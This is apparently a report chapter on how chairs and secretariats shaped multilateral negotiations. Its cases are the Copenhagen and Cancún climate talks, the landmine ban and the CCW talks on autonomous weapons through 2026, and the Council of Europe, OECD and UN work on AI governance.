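About thirty leaders worked on the final deal while some ninety others waited outside. The United States then settled the main points with China, India, Brazil and South Africa in a closed meeting. The other delegations received the resulting text, the Copenhagen Accord, very late. Many objected to how it was negotiated, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

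Still, Monheim's interviewees said that the five governments discussed their interests more constructively in the closed meeting than delegates had in the main talks, and the five did reach a compromise. Tolba had used a small group to similar effect in the ozone negotiations. But he did so months before the final conference, which gave other governments time to respond to the draft, whereas in Copenhagen they had a few hours.

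### Mexico's approach

Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, settled the rivalry among his ministries early by putting the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, in charge and having the environment ministry advise her on substance. She and her team spent the year consulting widely, including with Bolivia, Venezuela and their allies, who had felt ignored in Copenhagen. Figueres, who had just taken over the climate secretariat, supported them mostly behind the scenes.

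The Mexican hosts of the Cancún climate talks repeatedly promised that there would be "no Mexican text". Delegates could join any of the small informal meetings on the main disputes, and in the second week ministers from rich and poor countries led consultations on them. On the last day Espinosa, the conference president, nevertheless released a compromise text, and the delegates gave her a standing ovation. Delegates were evidently willing to accept a text from the presidency once they had seen how it was produced.

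Bolivia alone objected to the final package. Under the usual consensus rule, its objection would have blocked the package, but Espinosa declared a consensus and the conference adopted the Cancún Agreements. Monheim calls her ruling borderline. She could rule this way because almost everyone wanted the agreement and trusted her, and perhaps also because Bolivia had little power to retaliate. A conference president would be unlikely to overrule China or the United States in this way.

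### Monheim's study

Kai Monheim, a German lawyer and political scientist, studied both pairs and added a third from trade, in which WTO members failed to launch a new round of talks in Seattle in 1999 and succeeded in Doha in 2001. His doctoral thesis, *The 'power of process'* (2013), uses 62 interviews and his observations of climate and trade summits between 2010 and 2012. Climate is the main case, with 55 interviews averaging about an hour. He spoke to senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, the Danish and Mexican organisers, and observers.

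He examined four things: whether the process was open and inclusive, how capable the organisers were, whether delegates accepted the president's authority, and whether they explained their interests or merely defended fixed positions. All the interviewees said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, and 97 percent said it was exclusive. For Cancún, 76 percent called the process transparent and 87 percent called it inclusive. Support for Espinosa was 95 percent.

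Monheim then considered whether interests or power alone could explain the results. He found that the main countries' interests had hardly changed in a year. Power does not explain the difference well either, because all the major powers had accepted the compromise in Copenhagen and still could not get the conference to adopt it. He concluded that good management significantly increases the chance of agreement, though it can't make governments act against their interests.

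The failure to adopt the Copenhagen accord is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view. The United States and the four large emerging economies had agreed on its substance among themselves, but weaker states blocked it, largely on procedural grounds.

The interviews are less convincing because Monheim conducted them after everyone knew which summit had succeeded, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as a well-run one. The answers about Copenhagen are also too uniform to show whether the delegations that felt most excluded were the ones that objected.

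Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge scholar of climate negotiations, raises a related problem in her *Global Policy* review of Monheim's 2015 book. She accepts his main point about process but notes that the Danes and Mexicans used many of the same techniques. Delegates were suspicious of everything the Danes did but forgave the Mexicans' mistakes. She suspects that developing countries, which are the large majority, more readily trust a president who is one of their own. If so, Monheim was partly measuring the effect of where the organisers came from, which better management cannot change.

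### How much the pairs can show

Cancún also had an easier task than Copenhagen. Depledge argues that its main achievement was to ratify what Copenhagen had produced. Expectations were much lower, and fewer delegates and very few heads of government came. Monheim acknowledges that negotiators built on the Copenhagen Accord, but Depledge gives this considerably more weight than he does.

Many of his interviewees also said that the first failure had increased the pressure to agree. Small countries had particular reason to worry, because the large powers might have moved the negotiations to their own meetings after a second collapse. This pressure could have led some of the states that objected in 2009 to accept a similar deal in 2010, no matter how Mexico ran the conference.

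In all three pairs the successful meeting came second, so we cannot separate the effects of better handling from those of the earlier failure. Depledge mentions another such pair, the climate talks that broke down in The Hague in 2000 and succeeded in Bonn in 2001. Jan Pronk, a Dutch minister, presided over both meetings, and Mayr presided over the end of Cartagena and over Montreal. Neither success required a change of president, though each president may have learned from the earlier failure.

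Monheim also chose his cases because the talks first failed and later succeeded, so his sample leaves out well-run conferences that failed and badly run ones that succeeded.

The two climate meetings are still good evidence that poor handling can prevent a formal agreement after the major powers have settled its substance, but much weaker evidence that good handling can bring them to settle it. The two biosafety meetings are weaker evidence for both claims, because the exporters' alternatives and the terms of the deal changed between the first meeting and the second. Mayr's round table probably helped the groups find the new terms sooner, but he had already tried something similar in Cartagena without success.

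According to Depledge, Mexico would have hosted the 2009 conference if it had not swapped turns with Denmark. Mexico would probably not have secured the comprehensive treaty that many people expected, because the United States and the large emerging economies were only prepared to accept much less. But Espinosa might well have persuaded the other delegations to adopt the accord.

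## Landmines and autonomous weapons

A chair in arms talks can hardly declare a consensus over the objection of Russia or the United States, as Espinosa did over Bolivia's at Cancún. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, any member state can block a decision. In 1996 a core group that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines gave up on the CCW and had its own treaty ready to sign fourteen months later. Governments that want rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have been discussing them in the CCW since 2014.

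### How Canada took landmines out of the CCW

Landmines killed and maimed thousands of civilians a year in the mid-1990s, often long after the wars in which soldiers had laid them. The CCW's members tightened their rules in May 1996, but armies could still use the mines, and governments could delay some technical requirements for nine years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, had spent the CCW sessions looking for governments that wanted to go further.

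Canada invited governments to a strategy meeting on landmines in Ottawa in October 1996. The organisers circulated a declaration beforehand and asked governments to come as full participants only if they supported a ban, so opponents could listen but could not weaken the declaration. Fifty governments came as full participants, and another 24 sent observers.

On the last day of the October 1996 Ottawa conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the participants back in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. He had told the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about his plan, but very few governments, and some allies were annoyed. He had no UN mandate or agreed text, but he had settled the aim, the deadline and the place of signature before anyone could object.

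The core group, which included Austria, Belgium, Norway, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland, divided the work. Austria wrote the draft treaty, and governments discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Meanwhile, campaigners lobbied in national capitals, and the ICRC supplied medical evidence and a study casting doubt on the military value of mines. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a ban, and the organisers allowed only states that supported it to participate fully in the final negotiation in Oslo.

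The United States had wanted to negotiate a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that also works by consensus, but negotiations on mines never began there. The comparison is unusually close because it involves the same weapon, the same year and many of the same governments. However, the aim in Geneva was a ban that Russia and China would also accept, which was harder to achieve.

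American negotiators came to Oslo in September with demands that included an exception for Korea, another for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a longer transition. The rules allowed the conference to decide by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could threaten to stay outside the treaty but could not block it. Jacob Selebi, the South African who presided, gave the Americans an extra day to find support, after which they withdrew their proposals. The conference adopted the treaty without needing a vote. Campaigners sat in the room as observers and could speak.

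In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

The landmine ban could probably have been achieved without Canada. The campaign was already strong, and Belgium had passed a national ban in 1995. Elections in Britain and France in the spring of 1997 brought in governments that favoured a ban, and Princess Diana, who had drawn attention to mine victims in Angola, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. A decade later Norway used the same method to get a treaty on cluster munitions, so another member of the core group could have led the landmine negotiations. But a government had to set a date and leave the consensus forum, and in October 1996 no government except Canada's had offered to.

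### What the mine ban changed

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. More than 160 states eventually did, including Italy, once a major exporter of mines. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Only about a dozen of the roughly fifty countries that once produced mines still do or reserve the right to.

There is some evidence that the treaty also influenced the United States. American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 the Obama administration renounced them everywhere except on the Korean peninsula. But Congress stopped exports in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. Donald Trump lifted Obama's restrictions in 2020. Joe Biden restored them in 2022 and then, in November 2024, approved sending mines to Ukraine,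 which was a party to the treaty.

Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the Russian threat, and all five have now left. The treaty seems to have made mines embarrassing for a powerful country that could do without them, but it has done much less to restrain governments that believe they need them.

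Much of the Mine Ban Treaty's benefit did not depend on the great powers joining. Many of the worst minefields were in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, which could join, get help clearing mines and stop laying new ones.

### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

The CCW's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, is a handful of people in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva who prepare documents, organise meetings and advise the chair. Governments often pay their contributions late, and in 2017 the first planned session of the expert group on autonomous weapons was cancelled for lack of money. The unit could not have organised anything like UNEP's comparison of ozone models. The chairs, who were ambassadors with small teams of their own, did the drafting.

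Diplomats met informally from 2014 and then as a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Governments developing such weapons could easily accept the principles because they created no new obligations. One principle also described the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, which anyone who wanted to keep the talks there could cite.

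The 2021 Review Conference, the CCW's main meeting every five years, failed to agree on negotiations, notably because Russia and the United States opposed them, according to Amnesty International UK. The organisation compared the situation to the one that led to the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new international law, and Fortune (2021) reported that some saw the failure as the best opportunity in years. But no government did what Axworthy had done, and the experts continued to meet.

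### The chair's rolling text

From 2024 the experts worked under a new three-year mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. Delegations could discuss a complete document without formally agreeing to any part of it until the end.

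He also showed the draft to governments and organisations outside the CCW. In January 2026 he took observers through his team's latest changes in an online meeting, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The draft would prohibit some weapons and regulate others, and it emphasises the role of humans in using force. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments in early September to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

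Governments disagreed mainly about how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control over them. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judged that they might not settle these points, and that even if they did, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The second part of that forecast proved right. On the first, the experts did better than she feared. The CCW's members agreed on a definition and some basic principles in September 2026, according to Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

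Supporters of a treaty had to give up a good deal to get that agreement. On the last scheduled day, the chair stopped the clock and asked members to return at 7.30 that evening to finish the report, according to what appears to be the United Nations transcript. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* describes about fifteen hours of closed meetings. It summarizes a Washington Post story based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, far more than any other delegation.

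The two delegations succeeded in removing requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a reference to ethics, and a provision that a person check certain targets before a strike. The report also dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The draft had referred to international law as a whole, but the final version covered only humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

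The weakened report still went beyond the 2019 principles. It characterised the weapons, affirmed that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. By getting it adopted, In den Bosch secured the consent of Russia and the United States. He might have published the stronger draft under his own name, but both countries could then have ignored all of it.

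The rolling text also helped supporters of a treaty to organise, because governments are easier to recruit to a particular draft than to the general idea of a treaty. By the end of the session 76 states were calling for negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW members. The CCW decides by consensus, however, so this majority could not start negotiations on its own.

### The General Assembly votes

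Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they could win votes. In December 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), he received 58 submissions, and a campaign research project found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to negotiate it in a new forum, partly because the Assembly could consider ethics and human rights law, which the CCW talks had neglected. The September 2026 cuts suggest that this concern was justified.

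In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold a meeting on the subject in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the meeting in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

Opposition grew stronger as the resolutions called for more. In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to support a call for negotiations, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an agency report in The Straits Times. The United States and Israel had joined the opponents, and China abstained.

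A UN General Assembly resolution cannot oblige states to negotiate, but the Assembly can convene a treaty conference by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### What the November 2026 Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

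Russia objected on the first morning to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda, and for much of the week delegates met informally behind closed doors. On the last day Egypt's delegation, shut out because Egypt is not a member, shouted at the president, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. The dispute in Geneva helped Russia, the main opponent, use up time, whereas the core group at Oslo had used rules on participation to keep opponents from weakening the ban.

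Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the final days. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but agency reports support his outline. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets. On Friday, the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", which would mainly restate existing law, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

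At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the talks will miss Guterres's deadline of the end of 2026, and any member can still block a draft in 2028. The procedural dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how members apply the CCW's existing rules.

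Diplomats at the talks disagreed about how isolated Russia was. One told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested other countries were behind Russia, according to a report reproduced in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The Guardian's sources said the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States had also asked for a non-binding result, so it could let Russia do most of the objecting and still get roughly what it wanted.

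The bargaining went almost entirely Russia's way because Russia could accept ending without a decision, while the majority feared that outcome. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer told journalists. In Moravcsik's terms, the majority had a poor fallback. Supporters of the landmine ban in 1997 had a separate negotiation to turn to, with a date and a draft. In November 2026 the seven sponsors had a large majority behind them but had not announced a conference of their own.

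### Whether to leave

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that several observers and former military officials now say governments should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munition and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that governments could negotiate a treaty through such a process in fifteen months. They could also restore what they gave up in September and decide by vote.

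They would almost certainly do so without Russia, the United States and Israel, but it is less clear who else would stay away. According to the Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but European and NATO countries were open to a new protocol, as was China. The mine ban would have been much weaker if Britain, France, Germany and Italy had stayed out.

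A treaty without the leading producers would also achieve less for autonomous weapons than it did for mines. Countries that joined the mine ban could make their own fields safe whatever Russia did, but giving up autonomous weapons they do not have would not protect them from a neighbour's. Compliance would be harder to check, because the same drone may attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software. Armies are also competing to acquire these weapons, whereas many had concluded by 1997 that they could manage without mines. Proposals for a coalition of willing states on frontier AI raise the same difficulty.

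An outside treaty might still have some effect on the producers. Members could refuse to buy such weapons or supply parts, and allies could demand human control in joint operations with American forces. The effect would depend on which countries joined, and American conduct on mines suggests that any wider restraint would come slowly and be easy to reverse.

The case for staying in the CCW is stronger than campaigners usually acknowledge. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that the "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which governments already agree. The September report supports this, because Russia and the United States accepted language on human control that a separate treaty could not have imposed on them. CCW members could not agree on negotiations in 2021, but in 2026 they at least agreed to prepare an instrument. In den Bosch's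 text probably contributed to that, although the spread of these weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere also made the subject more urgent. But if two more years of talks produce only another restatement of existing law, the weapons will have spread further.

Governments can work in more than one forum. Those that wrote the mine ban stayed in the CCW, and a core group could prepare a separate treaty on autonomous weapons while its members keep attending the expert talks. The group would have a better starting point than Axworthy did, because it could use in den Bosch's draft from before the September cuts.

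## The Council of Europe and OECD secretariats on AI

Governments that wanted common rules for civilian AI could use existing forums, whereas Canada had to build one for landmines. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, had been writing treaties for some seventy years, including widely used ones on cybercrime and data protection. Its work on AI led to a binding convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, specialised in non-binding policy standards. It produced AI principles in 2019 and, in 2025, a system through which companies report how they manage the risks of their AI.

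### Preparing the convention

The Council of Europe's governments made AI a priority in 2019 and set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. Only member states had a formal say in its decisions, but the United States, Canada, Japan, the EU, the OECD, companies and campaign groups could speak and submit papers. In December 2020 the committee published a study in favour of a binding treaty. It proposed a "framework convention", which sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to apply them. The committee reasoned that detailed obligations might be premature, that more states would accept general ones, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation.

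This choice limited what campaigners could achieve later, because they were arguing for strong clauses in a type of treaty meant to be general. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over negotiating the text. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, joined the 46 members, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Schneider prepared the working drafts with the secretariat's help, so the staff's wording reached delegations under the chair's name. Climate officials have described a similar arrangement as a way to get their suggestions accepted.

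It is very hard for outsiders to tell which words came from the staff. In the 1960s the Council of Europe rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties, and decided instead to issue a report explaining each text without revealing what individual delegations had wanted. The AI committee released four drafts but no record of governments' positions. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study by a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, gives the best account of those positions and therefore relies on interviews with people involved.

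Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The Commission, which negotiated for all the EU's members, also controlled the pace. The EU was still writing its AI Act, a detailed law for its own market, and the Commission wanted to avoid a treaty that might conflict with it. Commission officials deliberately slowed the committee's work until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiations did not begin until the following spring. Schneider could do little about this because EU members made up more than half the Council of Europe.

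### A drafting group without outsiders

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part formally and could attend the plenary sessions. Governments kept them out of the drafting group, which settled the wording, and classified its documents. In the landmine talks, by contrast, campaigners had been present. Officials told Hoxtell that these restrictions saved time and let governments speak frankly after earlier leaks. They also went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

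The outside groups received drafts but had little time to comment on them, and confidentiality made it hard to consult their own members. In plenary sessions they often repeated their written comments aloud to make sure someone had noted them. They still won a few modest changes. Article 16 requires states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the explanatory report mentions environmental assessments. This suggests that the exclusion reduced the groups' influence but did not end it.

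Companies were also outside the drafting group but seem to have minded much less. They wanted the treaty to be compatible with the OECD's principles and the AI Act, and they realised early that it would probably create no direct obligations for them. Their attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the committee released its July 2023 draft.

### How the clause on companies changed

The convention's first draft, from June 2022, applied to AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave specific rights to people affected by AI systems, such as the right to have a human review a decision. A revised draft published in February 2023 was largely the same. The July 2023 draft removed the direct coverage of companies and the specific rights, and the final text restored neither. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,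 traces the changes through the published versions.

The July draft was the first the committee published after serious negotiation began. The United States had made clear from the start that it would accept binding rules on the government's own use of AI, and on contractors acting for public agencies, but not on the private sector in general. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order, issued that October, applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore wanted an "opt-in" model, under which the treaty would cover private companies only if a member state chose to include them. The Commission preferred an "opt-out" model, which would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans.

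The opt-in model largely prevailed. Under Article 3 of the final treaty, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission had insisted on the declaration. Hoxtell notes that this solution allowed the United States to sign without openly exempting its companies from a human-rights treaty.

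The United States had no vote in the committee, so its leverage came from how much other governments wanted its signature. France, Germany and several other EU members preferred a looser treaty with many parties to an ambitious one with few. They could accept a looser treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained. In Moravcsik's terms, both sides had good alternatives to an agreement, but only the EU wanted a wide membership enough to make concessions.

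The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the result "a get-out clause for the private sector". That is a little too harsh, since no party can ignore companies altogether. But "other appropriate measures" could mean almost anything, and Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations by three parties or signatories so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.

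The Americans lost the other main argument, over national security. They wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that governments such as China's could not join and then cite security to excuse abuses. EU governments regarded security as a national responsibility. They had exempted it from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, so the committee left it out. The United States and the EU, the two strongest participants, each excluded something that its own politics would not allow, and each eventually accepted the other's exclusion.

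It is hard to credit Schneider with the clause on companies. He wanted a binding but flexible treaty and got one, but Washington and much of Europe wanted the same thing. The drafts do not show influence by Ege and colleagues' test either, because the committee's early text covered companies and was changed to accommodate the American position. A more forceful chair would have faced the same position. Schneider and the staff may have had more influence on the speed of the negotiations, since the committee finished in March 2024, about a year after serious talks began.

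### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl: fifteen Council of Europe members, the EU on behalf of its 27 members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, completing the process on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

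The convention is therefore not in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month waiting period. The EU does not count towards the three, and none of its members has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the other fifteen. Even if enough states had ratified on 23 October, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Schneider said he hoped it would enter into force "very soon", according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). His own country, Switzerland, signed in March 2025 but has not ratified.

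Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, summarises possible reasons for the delay from an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Some are routine, such as the need for parliamentary approval and new domestic laws. The EU could also use its existing AI Act to carry out most of the treaty. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would meet regularly once the treaty was in force. It could not impose penalties, but it would interpret the treaty and monitor how states applied it. Signing gives a government some of the credit without that scrutiny, although the government must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

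The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention took more than two and a half years to enter into force and later attracted members from around the world, so two years is not yet a sign of failure. The American signature is a bigger problem. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, so the other parties may have weakened the clause on companies for a country that never joins. But Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted the weaker clause and might have stayed away without it.

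### The OECD's AI Principles

The OECD moved faster because it asked governments for less. In 2018 its committee on digital policy set up a group of more than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. OECD staff organised the work of the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Diplomats then negotiated a recommendation based on the group's advice, and ministers adopted it in May 2019.

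The recommendation has five principles for AI systems: broadly shared benefits, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also advises governments on matters such as research and training. The first Trump administration supported it, though it was generally sceptical of international regulation. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles taken from the OECD text, which added China, India and Russia to the countries backing them. According to Hoxtell, 48 states and the EU had adopted the OECD version by 2024.

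The OECD's AI work partly fits Bauer and colleagues' picture of its officials as waiting for requests, because a committee of governments commissioned it. But the staff chose much of the expertise that governments saw and turned a wide range of advice into something that officials could accept within months. Governments would probably have adopted similar principles elsewhere. An EU expert group published guidelines on many of the same topics in April 2019, and few governments were likely to object to fairness or accountability in general.

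The OECD's definition of an AI system is better evidence of influence than support for a principle such as transparency, which a state can endorse without changing anything. A definition in a binding law helps to decide which systems the law covers. In November 2023, OECD governments revised their definition to describe a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's convention uses almost the same words, and the AI Act has a closely related definition. Companies had lobbied the treaty's negotiators to follow the OECD. Negotiators in Strasbourg and Brussels found it useful to start from a text their governments had already accepted, although the OECD had no power to impose its wording.

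### Reporting on the Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU, has no permanent secretariat and often relies on the OECD for technical work. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the sudden spread of systems such as ChatGPT. OECD staff surveyed members about the risks and opportunities they saw. In October the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, protecting models from theft, publishing their capabilities and limits, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

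A code like this is hard to assess unless companies explain what they are doing. The OECD therefore developed a questionnaire, tried it out with companies in 2024 and opened it for general use in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the replies. Twenty organisations, most of them not frontier developers, submitted reports in the first round in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

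OECD staff later analysed these first reports and found that companies commonly tested systems by deliberately trying to make them fail, while tools for marking AI-generated content were less developed and mostly confined to the largest firms. The analysis is useful for comparing what companies say about themselves, and a smaller developer could learn from it. But it is weak evidence of what the companies actually do, because it relies on their own answers and comes from the organisation that runs the framework. The framework does not require any outsider to inspect a model or interview employees, whereas some government AI safety institutes test models themselves.

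The reporting framework probably depended more on the OECD than the code did. The G7 governments and companies had already been discussing voluntary commitments, and the United States had obtained some from leading AI companies in July 2023. But the G7 presidency changes every year, and a government has little reason to keep collecting reports after its term ends. The OECD's permanent staff could continue the work from Japan's presidency through Italy's and Canada's, although they could not require companies to answer the questions or penalise them for vague answers.

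### Who was missing

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that like-minded alliances are best placed to cooperate deeply on AI, while broader groups have less common ground. One of them, Andrew Wyckoff, previously ran the OECD directorate responsible for technology policy, so he knows such groups' advantages well and may be inclined to favour them. The speed of the OECD's work supports their argument. The Council of Europe also produced binding rules on AI, where most international bodies had adopted only voluntary ones. But even these like-minded governments could not agree to cover companies by default or include national security, because their disagreements came largely from domestic law and politics.

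Limited membership also left the Council of Europe with few participants from outside the rich world. China, India and Russia were absent from the negotiations. Its staff have since tried to widen participation, including through talks with the African Union. Uruguay became the first Latin American signatory in September 2025, and Chile, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in becoming observers. Any state can apply to join the treaty, but the existing parties must approve unanimously. Countries that join late also accept a text they did not write, which developing countries had complained about in the talks on the IAEA's statute.

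The staff can offer such countries practical help. They worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, to develop a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can use it without signing the treaty. About a hundred people from thirty countries attended a training session in June 2025. It is uncertain how much of this work the Council of Europe can keep paying for, especially because it lost Russia's contributions when it expelled the country in 2022.

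The conference of the parties could give new members more influence than they had over the treaty's text. The treaty leaves the conference's rules of procedure to the states that ratify, and those rules will determine how much governments must disclose and what part outside groups can play. A developing country that ratified early could help write them. So far only the EU has ratified.

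## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The Council of Europe and the OECD could agree on AI texts partly because most of the world's governments did not help write them. The UN has tried to include every government. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, campaigners and scientists discuss policy for up to two days a year. Neither body can make rules, and neither deals with military AI. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

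### From an advisory body to the General Assembly

The panel and the dialogue both began as proposals from the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of about forty experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The office of his technology envoy served as the group's secretariat. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the process back to a 2021 report in which Guterres called for stronger governance of new technologies. In January 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which coordinates digital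 policy across the UN.

Guterres and his staff therefore raised the subject, chose the experts and supported their work, which is a good example of agenda-setting by a secretariat. But people had been calling for years for an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel, and someone else would probably have proposed one. The Secretary-General's office more plausibly influenced where the panel was housed. Governments could have relied on the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI summits, but they put the new panel inside the UN, where every member state had a say in its terms.

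Governments kept the advisory body's inexpensive, non-binding proposals and scaled back or dropped others. The body had proposed a dialogue twice a year and a panel that would publish an annual survey, quarterly digests and special reports. The Assembly approved one Dialogue and one report a year, plus thematic briefs if the panel thinks them necessary. The advisory body had also recommended a global fund for AI and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The resolution provides for neither, although ODET already does some of the work that such an office would have done.

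### Five months of drafts

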